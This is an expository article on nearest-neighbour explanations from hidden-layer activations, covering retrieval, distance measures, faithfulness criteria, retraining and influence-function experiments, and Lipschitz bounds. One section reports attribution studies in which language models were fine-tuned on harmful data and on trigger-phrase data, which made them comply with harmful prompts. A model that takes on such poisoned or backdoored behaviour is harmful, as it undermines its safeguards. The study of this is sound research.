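# Nearest neighbours in hidden layers as explanations of a neural network's predictions

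## Layers, representations and how neighbours are retrieved

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in those steps, often millions of them. A network can therefore classify traffic signs or tumours accurately even though the people who run it have no readable explanation for a particular answer. The field of explainable AI tries to provide such explanations. Some methods highlight the parts of the input that mattered most. Example-based methods present other cases instead. For a scan that the network labels malignant, they can show the scans in its training data that most resemble it.

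A computer can search for similar examples only after someone has defined similarity. One definition uses the numbers that the network computes partway through processing an input. The search compares these numbers with those for a collection of stored examples and returns the examples whose numbers are closest. A person who sees those examples will tend to assume that the network makes much the same prediction for them as for the input. Testing that assumption requires some notation.

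### A network as a chain of layers

A network does its arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector) from the layer before it and computes a new one. The units that compute one number each are neurons, and the numbers are their activations. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, accordingly write a network as a chain of functions, each with its own adjustable weights. Let $h_l(x)$ stand for the vector of activations that an input $x$ produces at layer $l$, its representation at that layer. Layer 0 is the input itself, so $h_0(x) = x$. Everything after layer $l$ forms a second function, $g_l$, the later layers, and the whole network is

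$$f(x) = g_l(h_l(x)).$$

The network can be cut at any layer. Cutting it at layer 0 makes $g_0$ the entire network, while cutting it at the last hidden layer often leaves $g_l$ as a single linear map.

A classifier ends in one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$. Take $f(x)$ to be this vector of scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{C} e^{z_m}}.$$

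Two inputs can have "similar predictions" in the sense that they share a predicted label (the top-scoring class) or that their output distributions (the full set of class probabilities) are close, and neither implies the other. With three classes (cat, dog, horse), logits of (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) give probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, while logits of (2.0, 1.9, 0.1) give 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07. The label is "cat" both times, but the distributions are quite different, and the margin between the top two logits has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.1. Swapping those two logits in the second example, to get (1.9, 2.0, 0.1), changes the probabilities only slightly, to 0.44, 0.49 and 0.07, but changes the label to "dog".

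### Retrieving the neighbours

The retrieval itself is short:

1. Choose a layer $l$, a distance and a number $k$.
2. Run every stored example $x_i$ through the network as far as layer $l$, and save $h_l(x_i)$ along with the example's label.
3. Do the same for the query, the input whose prediction needs explaining, to get $h_l(x)$.
4. Compute the distance from $h_l(x)$ to each saved vector and sort the results.
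5. Return the $k$ closest examples, the neighbours, with their labels.

Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, use almost exactly this method, but also make a separate prediction from the most common label among the neighbours, each weighted $1/k$. For a photograph of a cat, with $k = 10$ and the 14th convolutional layer of the image network ResNet18, the method returned ten training photographs of cats, most of them with white fur around the mouth or chest.

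The labels in step 5 come from the dataset, usually from a human annotator. They are not the network's predictions for those examples, some of which may well be wrong. None of the five steps uses $g_l$, so what the layers after $l$ do with the representations plays no part in choosing the neighbours.

The stored set is usually the training set, which ties the explanation to the data the network learned from, but the method works equally well with a test set. If the query belongs to the stored set, it must be excluded from the ranking, or it will be its own nearest neighbour. An input's neighbours also depend on the model, the layer and how the vector is extracted. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), a comparison of word similarities in language models, excludes the query and makes a separate neighbour list for each combination of these choices. It then scores the similarity of two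 lists by the share of their $k$ entries that they have in common.

The right number of neighbours, $k$, depends on whether a person has to inspect them. Papernot and McDaniel use 75 at every layer, because their method counts labels and nobody has to look at all the pictures. Dong and colleagues use 10 for their photographs, which is few enough for a person to inspect. They find that $k$ affects the accuracy of the vote much less than the choice of layer does.

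### Distance, angle and dot product

Three measures of closeness cover most of the literature. For vectors $a$ and $b$, Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance,

$$\|a-b\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

The dot product, $a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i$, is larger when the vectors point the same way and when they are long. Cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, divides out the lengths, so it depends only on the angle. Closer neighbours have a smaller Euclidean distance but a larger dot product or cosine similarity.

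Take the query representation (3, 4) and the stored representation (4, 3). The Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$, the dot product is $12 + 12 = 24$, and the cosine similarity is $24/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$. Two more stored vectors are enough to make the measures disagree completely:

| Stored vector | Euclidean distance to (3, 4) | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | **1.41** | 24 | 0.96 |
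| (1.5, 2) | 2.50 | 12.5 | **1.00** |
| (10, 5) | 7.07 | **50** | 0.89 |

Each measure gives a different nearest neighbour, but only because the vectors differ in length, as the identity $\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a \cdot b$ shows. Scaling every vector to length 1 reduces the right-hand side to $2 - 2\,a \cdot b$, so all three measures then produce the same ranking.

Dong and colleagues choose cosine similarity because it is unaffected by the changes of scale that operations such as convolution and pooling introduce. This is reasonable, but the later layers may still be sensitive to scale. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, use Euclidean distance but first standardize the representations by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise,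 a coordinate that ranges over hundreds would affect the distance far more than one that ranges between 0 and 1.

Some methods discard most of the detail in the activations. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) records only whether each hidden neuron is on or off, and measures similarity as the fraction of neurons on which two inputs agree. Patterns of 1011 and 1001 agree on three neurons out of four, for a similarity of 0.75. The rationale is that many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they compute a single linear function for all inputs with the same on/off pattern, so inputs with similar patterns probably fall under similar linear functions. Even two inputs with the same pattern can lie far apart, and the linear function they share may give them very different scores.

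### Turning feature maps and tokens into one vector

Finding neighbours this way requires a single vector per input, which layers in modern networks often don't produce. A convolutional layer in an image network produces feature maps, which form a grid of positions with one number per channel at each position. A channel is roughly a detector for some local pattern. The grid can be flattened into one long vector, which has 25,088 numbers for 512 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, or pooled, most simply by averaging each channel over the grid, which leaves 512. Unlike flattening, pooling discards where a pattern occurs. Suppose a single channel on a 2 by 2 grid responds at the top left for one image, (1, 0, 0, 0), and at the bottom right for another, (0, 0, 0, 1). The flattened vectors are 1.41 apart, but the averages are both 0.25, so the pooled distance is zero.

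Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute one vector per token at every layer. To get a single vector for the text, one has to pick a position or combine several. Rajani and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both models put a special marker token at the start of the text, and the marker's vector at the last layer gave the best results. Averaging over all positions, or taking the maximum in each coordinate, worked less well. In models that generate text from left to right, the natural counterpart is the last position, since the model predicts the next token from there.

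These choices also affect whether the equation $f(x) = g_l(h_l(x))$ holds, since it requires $h_l(x)$ to contain everything that the later layers receive. If those layers use the full grid, a pooled vector omits some of their input, and two images with identical pooled vectors can produce different outputs. A single token's vector from the middle of a transformer is also incomplete, because later layers use the other positions too. The marker's vector at the last layer of a BERT classifier is sufficient, because the final classification step uses nothing else. In ResNet18, shortcut connections carry a block's input around the convolutions inside the block, so the output of one such convolution is only part of what the rest of the network receives. Dong and colleagues compare all 20 of ResNet18's convolutional layers, most of which are inside or alongside such a shortcut.

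### Searching large collections

Computing the stored representations takes one pass through the data, and every query can reuse them. Comparing a query with all of them is the slow part, requiring about 25 billion multiplications for a million images at 25,088 numbers each. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain with real training examples, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) list this as a limitation of the method but note that efficient search techniques exist.

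Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which assigns each vector a short code so that similar vectors tend to receive the same code. A simple version draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a vector falls on. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) are about 16 degrees apart, so a random plane separates them with probability 16/180, or 9%. They fall on the same side of all ten planes about 39% of the time, compared with 0.1% for vectors at right angles. If the method uses ten independent sets of ten planes and treats every stored vector that matches the query in at least one set as a candidate, the chances of a match rise to roughly 99% and 1%. The computer then calculates exact distances only for the candidates. Hashing occasionally misses a close vector, so the result is the $k$ closest candidates, which may not be the $k$ closest stored vectors.

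Rajani and colleagues retrieve neighbours with FAISS, a software library that speeds up the search and reduces the memory it needs. They report that on datasets of under 2,000 examples their method is about 300 times as fast as influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction.

### From pneumonia cases to current research

The idea predates deep learning. In 1999, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues proposed using a trained model as a distance metric over its own training cases (*Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*). They had medicine in mind, where practitioners already reason from past cases. Their network predicted deaths from pneumonia, and the explanation for a prediction was the set of patients whose hidden-layer activations were closest to the new patient's in Euclidean distance. The paper gave no detailed results or user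 trials, according to Keane and Kenny's *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (2019). Around the same time, a group at the Korean Advanced Institute of Science and Technology also paired networks with case retrieval, but searched the raw inputs, weighting each feature by its importance to the network. Keane and Kenny found 21 distinct systems of this general type in twenty years of literature, but fewer than five papers that had adequately tested whether the cases helped anyone.

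In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) restated the proposal for deep networks: use the activations of the hidden layers to find the $k$ nearest neighbours, and report them alongside the prediction. He classed this as post-hoc interpretation, which may be useful without revealing how a model works, and warned that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the model computes. By 2020, surveys routinely covered the method. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) credits it with exposing information in the hidden representations, while *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) ranks explanation by example lowest in explanatory power among the formats it covers.

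*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction* uses its on/off similarity to find training labels that, if altered, might change a given prediction. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) tries to avoid having to choose a layer and distance. It plants an artificial response in the network around the query and returns the stored images that trigger it most strongly. Practical software does not necessarily use hidden-layer distance. Seldon, a machine-learning software company, demonstrates a tool in its documentation that retrieves similar training emails by gradient similarity, which compares the parameter changes that two examples would produce in training.

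*NObSP* (2026) retrieves neighbours by the cosine similarity of vectors that measure contributions to the predicted class. It states explicitly the usually implicit inference that the network forms its prediction for the query in much the same way as its predictions for the neighbours. This inference does not necessarily hold when neighbours are retrieved by raw hidden activations. Poché and colleagues observe that retrieval methods do not always check whether a neighbour's prediction matches the query's, and that a mismatch confuses the user.

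If $h_l(x)$ and $h_l(x')$ are identical and contain everything the later layers receive, then $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are also identical, whatever $g_l$ is. But real neighbours are some distance from the query, and $g_l$ can map that difference to a different output. This leaves open whether a small distance at layer $l$ means similar predictions, in the label or in the output distribution.

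## What a retrieved neighbour is taken to show

Someone who looks at a query next to one of its neighbours can draw three different conclusions about the network, and it is easy to slide from one to another. For a query $x$ and a neighbour $x_i$ from the training set, they are:

- The representation claim: the network represents the two examples alike at layer $l$, so $h_l(x)$ and $h_l(x_i)$ are close.
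- The output claim: the network gives the two examples similar outputs, so they share a predicted label or, more demandingly, have close output distributions.
- The training claim: the presence of $x_i$ in the training data helped to produce the prediction for $x$, so a network trained without $x_i$ would tend to treat $x$ differently.

Only the representation claim follows from the retrieval. The output claim depends on the later layers $g_l$, which the retrieval ignores. The training claim depends on how a different network, which nobody has trained, would behave. If the stored examples come from a test set, a neighbour can lie very close to the query and receive the same output, but it cannot have shaped the prediction, because the network never trained on it.

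Even the representation claim is weaker than it sounds, because a ranking always has a top $k$, however far away those examples are. Suppose two random training images are typically 10 units apart at layer $l$. A nearest neighbour at distance 1 is a close match, while one at distance 9.5 is hardly closer than a random image, yet both would be shown as "the nearest neighbour". Showing the distance, along with the typical distance between examples, would let a reader tell these cases apart.

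*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training data by similarity under a language model's own encoder. It claims only that the model represents a retrieved example and the input similarly, and it explicitly disclaims any influence of that example through training, because establishing this would require estimating what happens when the model is trained on different data.

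Whether a neighbour is a faithful explanation depends on which of these claims a reader takes it to support. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and attributes such conflicts partly to different assumptions about what an explanation claims about the model. The paper is about explanations that score or select parts of the input, not neighbours, but the same reasoning applies. A neighbour can accurately reflect distances at layer $l$ and still mislead a reader about the network's outputs.

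### Barack Obama and the basketball

An example from Papernot and McDaniel makes all three claims tempting. A ResNet trained on the ImageNet photo collection classifies a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium as "basketball", a mistake Stock and Cissé had earlier discussed in a study of bias. To find out what in the training data might account for it, Papernot and McDaniel compared the photograph with ImageNet's training images at the last hidden layer and displayed ten neighbours.

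All ten neighbours showed basketball players, seven of them black and three white. The balls resembled the football in colour and were often in the air near the top of the frame. Papernot and McDaniel conjectured that the football had contributed to the prediction. When they cropped it out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket". The ten new neighbours showed white tennis players, mostly in white clothes on green lawns, with a hand in the air.

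The ten images were the nearest neighbours *within the predicted class*. The search ignored every training image with another label, so all ten labels had to match the prediction. The match is therefore not strong evidence that the network placed the photograph among pictures of basketball. If the network had predicted "umbrella", the same procedure would have returned ten images labelled "umbrella". An unrestricted search might have returned ten basketball players, or four basketball players and six people in football helmets, but the restricted search would return the same ten images in either case.

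The restriction is odd because Papernot and McDaniel's own classification method relies on disagreement among neighbours. At every layer, it counts the neighbours whose labels differ from a candidate label. It then compares the total with the totals for a separate set of labelled examples to produce a score, which they call credibility, for how well the training data supports the prediction. When they gave pictures of letters to a network trained only on digits, the average credibility was 6%, while the network's top softmax probability averaged 33%. The disagreement among neighbours was a useful warning there, and a display limited to the predicted class would have removed it.

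The restriction also complicates the interpretation of skin colour. The people in the neighbouring images changed from mostly black to entirely white even though the man in the photograph stayed the same. That might reflect how the network handles skin colour, or just who appears in each class. If 70% of the "basketball" training images show black players, ten images picked at random from that class would include seven such images on average, so one has to know the share for the whole class to interpret the seven out of ten. Papernot and McDaniel are fairly cautious here, and offer the ball as an explanation that may apply in addition to the bias.

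The most informative part of the example is the crop, which doesn't require any neighbours. Cropping the image shows how the output responds to a changed input, so it provides direct evidence that something in the missing region mattered. It isn't a clean test of the ball, because cropping also changes the framing. The neighbours suggested the hypothesis that the crop tested. Neither the neighbours nor the crop shows that these ten training images produced the prediction. Showing that would require training the network without them.

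### A neighbour's label and the network's output

The caption under a displayed neighbour usually gives its recorded label, which need not be the network's own. For a query that the network classifies as "cat", the two labels can combine in four ways:

| Neighbour's recorded label | Network's label for the neighbour | Caption matches the query's prediction? | Network gives both the same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
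| cat | cat | yes | yes |
| cat | dog | yes | no |
| dog | cat | no | yes |
| dog | dog | no | no |

The caption misleads in the two middle rows. How often those cases occur depends on the network's accuracy on the stored examples. Papernot and McDaniel's network for reading house numbers classified 90.6% of its test images correctly, so if those images formed the stored set, about one in eleven would have a label the network doesn't predict. The share is usually smaller for training images, because training pushes the network to predict their labels. Sometimes the label itself is wrong, as with a handwritten 4 labelled 9 and a house number 5 labelled 1 that Papernot and McDaniel found among the test images.

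The remedy is to run each stored example through the rest of the network and save its output next to its representation, which takes little work. Anyone can then compare the two outputs for a particular pair, so the output claim need not be inferred. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) chooses a layer by label agreement, which compares the neighbour's recorded label, not the network's output for it, with the network's label for the query.

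Readers usually want an explanation to tell them what the network does with similar inputs, beyond the one input and its retrieved neighbour. Two measures from the literature on faithfulness address this.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, treat an explainer as a function $e$ that assigns an explanation $e(x)$ to each input. With a single nearest neighbour, $e(x)$ is the stored example $p$ closest to $x$. Let $C_p$ be the set of all inputs that have $p$ as their nearest stored example, and let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the network's predicted label. The consistency of the explanation at $x$ is

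$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \in C_p}\big(\hat{y}(x') = \hat{y}(x)\big),$$

the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same predicted label. The inputs $x'$ follow whatever distribution the system meets in practice. Averaging $m^c(x)$ over that distribution gives the consistency of the whole explainer.

Suppose that a stored photograph is the nearest neighbour of 20 equally likely inputs, and the network labels 17 of them "cat" and 3 "dog". Consistency is 17/20 = 0.85 for each cat input and 3/20 = 0.15 for each dog input. The average over the 20 is

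$$0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.745.$$

This average, 0.745, is the probability that someone who sees only the stored photograph, and guesses "cat" 85% of the time and "dog" 15% of the time, will match the network's label. Always guessing "cat" would do better, at 0.85. The average does not show that, for the three dog inputs, most readers who see the photograph will guess wrong.

Consistency compares the network's labels for the queries with one another, but not with its label for the neighbour. If the network labels the stored photograph "cat", 17 of the 20 queries agree with it, but only 3 do if the network labels it "dog". The consistency is 0.745 in both cases. A neighbour can even have a consistency of 1 when the network gives it a different label from every query it explains. Consistency therefore measures how well a neighbour identifies a group of inputs that the network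 treats similarly. Whether the network gives a query and its neighbour the same label needs a separate check for each pair.

Sufficiency can be a stricter requirement than consistency. It measures how often the network gives the same label as $x$ to the inputs to which the explanation for $x$ *applies*, including inputs that the explainer would pair with a different stored example. This requires a rule for when a stored example $p$ applies to an input. If $p$ applies only to inputs whose nearest stored example is $p$, sufficiency and consistency are the same. Dasgupta and colleagues also consider a distance threshold, where $p$ applies to every input within $\tau$ of it. Suppose the 20 inputs above all lie within the threshold, along with 30 others that have different nearest neighbours, and the network labels 19 of those 30 "cat" and 11 "dog". The counts are now 36 cats and 14 dogs, so sufficiency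 for a cat input is 36/50 = 0.72.

Estimating either measure from data requires several inputs with the same explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that $\frac{12}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{3}{\epsilon}$ inputs per possible explanation are enough to keep the mean squared error below $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, which still allows a typical error of about 0.3, that is 408 inputs for each stored example, or some 20 million for a stored set of 50,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer inputs will often be enough.

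Consistency is even harder to estimate when the explanation is a list of neighbours. There are more than $10^{40}$ ways to choose ten examples from 50,000, so nearly every query will have its own list. Dasgupta and colleagues show that when every explanation is unique, no finite sample can always distinguish an explainer with a consistency of 1 from one with a consistency of 0.5. Consistency is therefore most practical to estimate when each query has one neighbour and the stored set is small.

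The result also applies only to the population the inputs came from. Dasgupta and colleagues split census records into two groups with different proportions of high earners. Anchors, a method that explains predictions with rules, had the highest consistency in one group (0.934), while SHAP, which scores input features, had the highest in the other (0.885). A hospital that measures the consistency of retrieved neighbours on last year's patients may get a different figure when its patients change.

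Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a more direct approach to what readers learn. They measure how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions of the model's behaviour on related inputs, as a fraction of the possible improvement:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

An observer who improves from 70% to 79% has gained 9 of the 30 available percentage points, for a score of 0.3. Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to the explanations that 18 language models wrote for their own answers, with other language models as the observers, and found gains of 11% to 37%. They did not test neighbours, but their design would suit neighbours well. Both groups of observers would see the query and its prediction, and only one would see the neighbours. Their count of badly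 misleading cases would also be worth keeping, because between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong answer, even though the explanations helped on average.

### Removing the neighbours and retraining

Testing the training claim requires a different experiment, in which the network is retrained without the neighbours. Yadav and Chaudhuri did this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They picked 500 test images from each and found their nearest training images by cosine distance at the last layer. For each test image, they removed the $k$ nearest neighbours from the training data, retrained the network from scratch and recorded whether the predicted label had changed. They also recorded how much the loss on that image changed. The loss is lower when the network gives the correct label a higher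 probability.

| Neighbours removed | Labels changed, MNIST | Labels changed, CIFAR-10 | Mean loss change, MNIST | Mean loss change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% | +0.009 | −0.407 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% | +0.019 | −0.446 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% | +0.029 | −0.342 |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% | +0.024 | −0.075 |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% | +0.034 | −0.526 |

On MNIST, removing the neighbours from the training images changed no more than 5 of the 500 labels at any $k$. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to make up for the loss, which is plausible for a dataset with thousands of examples of each digit.

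I would be wary of treating the CIFAR-10 figures as much better evidence for the training claim, even though a fifth of the labels changed.

Training starts from random parameters and usually processes the data in random order, so two networks trained on identical data will label some test images differently. Yadav and Chaudhuri do not report a control network retrained with nothing removed. If retraining alone changed 20% of the labels, removing the neighbours would account for almost none of the effect, and if it changed 2%, removing them would account for most of it.

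The other results point towards the first possibility. Removing twenty neighbours changed no more labels than removing one, and the differences between the five percentages are about what sampling error would produce with 500 test images. If the neighbours had been supporting the correct answers, removing them should also have raised the loss, but it fell for 67% to 70% of the CIFAR-10 images. Something other than the missing neighbours probably made the retrained networks differ from the original.

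The experiment tests only whether a few neighbours were *necessary*, but they might have helped without being necessary. If the training set contains 500 nearly identical images, any 100 of which are enough to teach the network the right answer, removing 20 of them changes nothing, while removing all 500 changes the prediction. So even if removing the top $k$ neighbours has little effect, they may have contributed as part of a much larger group.

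### Influence functions

Retraining for every query is too expensive for most networks, so researchers often estimate its effect instead. An influence function estimates how the loss on a query would change if training gave one training example slightly more or less weight. It combines the gradients of the loss on the two examples, which record how each loss responds to small changes in the parameters, with the Hessian $H$, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss:

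$$I(x, x_i) = \nabla L(x)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla L(x_i).$$

With this sign convention, a positive value means that giving $x_i$ more weight would lower the loss on $x$. The formula contains no distance between representations. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the formula's problems. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is rarely the case for neural networks. The effect it estimates, that of removing one example, varies with the randomness of retraining and can miss the effects of groups of examples.

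Yadav and Chaudhuri repeated their experiment, removing the most influential training images instead of the nearest ones. No predicted labels changed on MNIST, and 19% to 23% changed on CIFAR-10, almost the same as for neighbours. They attribute the similarity to having searched for influential images among only 1,000 training images. But the results would also be similar if retraining itself caused most of the changes.

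The training examples that most influence a prediction often illustrate it poorly. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) found in *RelatIF* that these examples tend to be outliers or mislabelled, because examples that the network fits badly have large gradients and affect many predictions. They selected the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. These 50,000 selections contained only 4,869 different images, and the network gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. When the researchers divided each example's influence by its overall effect on the model, the selections covered about 26,430 images with an average probability of 0.928, and they looked more like sensible explanations.

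Making the examples look more relevant may also remove informative ones. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024), Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues planted rules in a collection of text messages, such as labelling every French message as spam, and checked that the network had learned them. They then measured the share of examples in an explanation that came under the relevant rule. It was 76% to 82% for ordinary influence functions but 20% to 30% for the adjusted version, which had filtered out many informative examples along with the outliers. Neither study establishes how hidden-layer neighbours would do on this test, but the result is a reason not to treat an example's resemblance to the query as a sign that training relied on it.

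### Tracing language-model outputs to training data

Similarity between representations has nonetheless done very well in some tests of training-data attribution, which means tracing a model's output to the training examples responsible for it. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues compared it with three influence-based methods on the language models Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a small dataset) and gave each method a test prompt. A method succeeded if its top-ranked training example belonged to the expected group: harmful examples for a harmful response, examples of the same class for a classification, or examples with the same hidden trigger phrase for a response triggered by that phrase.

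| Task | Llama2: representation similarity | Llama2: best influence method | Mistral: representation similarity | Mistral: best influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 97.7% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 21.2% |
| Emotion of a sentence | 88.5% | 33.2% | 92.2% | 43.8% |
| Type of grammatical change | 100% | 39.0% | 100% | 54.1% |
| Type of arithmetic problem | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
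| Trigger phrase, one of five | 100% | 42.6% | 95.7% | 20.0% |

The differences are large, but the test counts a retrieved example as correct if it belongs to the right group. If a model represents sad sentences similarly, a sad sentence will retrieve other sad sentences, whether or not those sentences affected the output. The high scores in the emotion and grammar tasks therefore mainly confirm the representation claim.

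The evidence is stronger for the harmful-data task, because Li and colleagues also trained models without the harmful examples. Llama2 complied with 0.48% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning on benign data alone, compared with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of benign and harmful data. The harmful examples as a group clearly caused the behaviour, and representation similarity identified members of that group. It remains unknown which of them mattered for a particular response.

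The rest of the list is also less reliable than the top-ranked example suggests. Li and colleagues looked at as many top-ranked examples as there were harmful examples in the data. In the 8% mixture, only 51.3% of these were harmful for Llama2. For Mistral, the figure was 16.1%, just twice the rate expected from random selection.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method had selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, examples selected by representation similarity produced better models than those selected by influence functions, while on arithmetic all the methods did about equally well. This shows that similar examples can be useful training data. It does not establish the training claim, which concerns the role of specific examples in a model that already exists.

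Sindlinger and colleagues came closer by removing every training example with a particular property, such as a grammatical construction, and training a second model on the rest. If only the original model handles the construction correctly, it must have learned this from the removed examples, and a good attribution method should find them. The researchers tested influence functions this way in small language models and found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but often lacked the property itself. They did not test hidden representations, but they describe an earlier study of factual knowledge in which simple word overlap found the relevant training examples more reliably than embeddings did. The success of representation similarity in Li and colleagues' tasks may therefore not extend to facts.

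Another option is to change the representation. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) introduces AirRep, which trains a representation so that dot products between examples score influence. This keeps the speed of a neighbour search, but the neighbours reflect a representation built for attribution rather than the activations the original model uses to make its prediction. The evaluation covers only fine-tuning.

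If raw hidden representations were a good substitute for influence, the two approaches would at least rank training documents similarly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested this with twelve attribution methods on seven language models and five tasks. They compared methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models and word overlap. For random pairs of training documents, they used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher, a test on which guessing is right 50% of the time. Accuracy often exceeded 75% between methods that used the same kind of information, but never exceeded 65% between methods based on internal states and methods based on gradients. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods of different kinds are not reliable proxies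 for one another. They did not retrain models to find out which ranking was right, so the disagreement does not by itself count against hidden representations.

They also read some of the lists. Examples in which a model refuses an unsafe request often appeared next to examples in which it states its knowledge cutoff date, although the topics are unrelated. Neither is ordinary task-solving, which may be why the models represent them alike. But a user who asked why a model had refused a request, and received a training example about its cutoff date, could not conclude that the model had learned to refuse from this example.

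## Why closeness seems to imply similar predictions, and where the inference fails

People who display neighbours usually assume that inputs close together in a hidden layer get similar predictions. Papernot and McDaniel briefly give a reason, which is that the training points they retrieve explain a prediction because the network processes them much as it processes the query. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) states the more cautious expectation that inputs with similar internal activations will typically, but not always, share a true label. In a test with ten classes, the hidden activations formed clusters of one label each.

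Spelled out, the argument for the output claim has three premises:

1. Completeness: the output depends only on the vector that the search compares.
2. Stability: the later layers change their output little when that vector moves a short distance.
3. Proximity: the neighbour lies within that short distance of the query.

If all three premises hold, the network gives the query and the neighbour similar outputs. The argument is valid only if "short distance" means the same thing in the stability premise and the proximity premise. Nearly every network is stable over some distance, and every query has a nearest neighbour, but that neighbour may be a thousand times farther away than the distance over which the network is stable.

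### Vectors that leave something out

Completeness holds for the full output of a layer in a feedforward network, where each layer passes its result only to the next. It generally fails for an averaged vector. If the next layer multiplies only the top-left value of a feature map by 5, it returns 5 for the map (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0 for (0, 0, 0, 1), although both maps average 0.25. ResNets average their own feature maps just before the final linear layer, so an averaged vector is complete only at that point.

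A single token's vector is incomplete for a different reason. Transformers combine information from different positions through an operation called attention, which Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with guaranteed stability, write as

$$\text{Att}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X W_V.$$

Each row of $X$ is one token's vector, $d$ is the length of that vector, and the $W$ matrices hold constants set in training. The softmax gives each position a set of weights that sum to 1, and the new vector at that position is the weighted sum of the rows of $X W_V$. In models that generate text from left to right, the sum covers only that position and the ones before it.

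Suppose two texts have two tokens each, with one number per token. The last token's number is 1 in both texts, but the first token's number is 2 in one and −2 in the other. A search that compares only last positions puts these texts at distance zero. If the next attention layer weights both positions equally and $W_V$ is 1, the last position becomes 1.5 in one text and −0.5 in the other, and a final step that depends on the sign gives them different labels. This can happen however stable the later layers are, because the texts differ in a vector that the search did not compare. Comparing the vectors at all positions would include everything the later layers use to make the prediction, as would comparing last positions after the final attention layer.

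### Lipschitz constants and the safe radius

To test stability, one needs to know how far the output can move for a given movement of the representation. A function $g$ is Lipschitz if there is a number $L$ such that

$$\|g(a) - g(b)\| \le L\,\|a-b\| \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

The smallest such $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two points. Any larger number also satisfies the inequality and is an upper bound on the constant.

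Suppose the network predicts class $y$ for a query with representation $h$. For every other class $j$, let $s_j(h) = z_y - z_j$ be the gap between the two logits, and let $L_j$ be the Lipschitz constant of that gap as a function of $h$. For a representation $h'$ at distance $d$ from $h$, the gap can have shrunk by at most $L_j d$:

$$s_j(h') \ge s_j(h) - L_j d.$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as $d < s_j(h)/L_j$. The predicted label stays the same if every gap stays positive, so it cannot change within

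$$r = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{s_j(h)}{L_j}.$$

This distance $r$ is the safe radius. Work on certified robustness, meaning attempts to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a prediction, usually calculates it for the input. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) use a separate constant for each gap. The derivation also holds for a hidden representation, with $g_l$ in place of the whole network.

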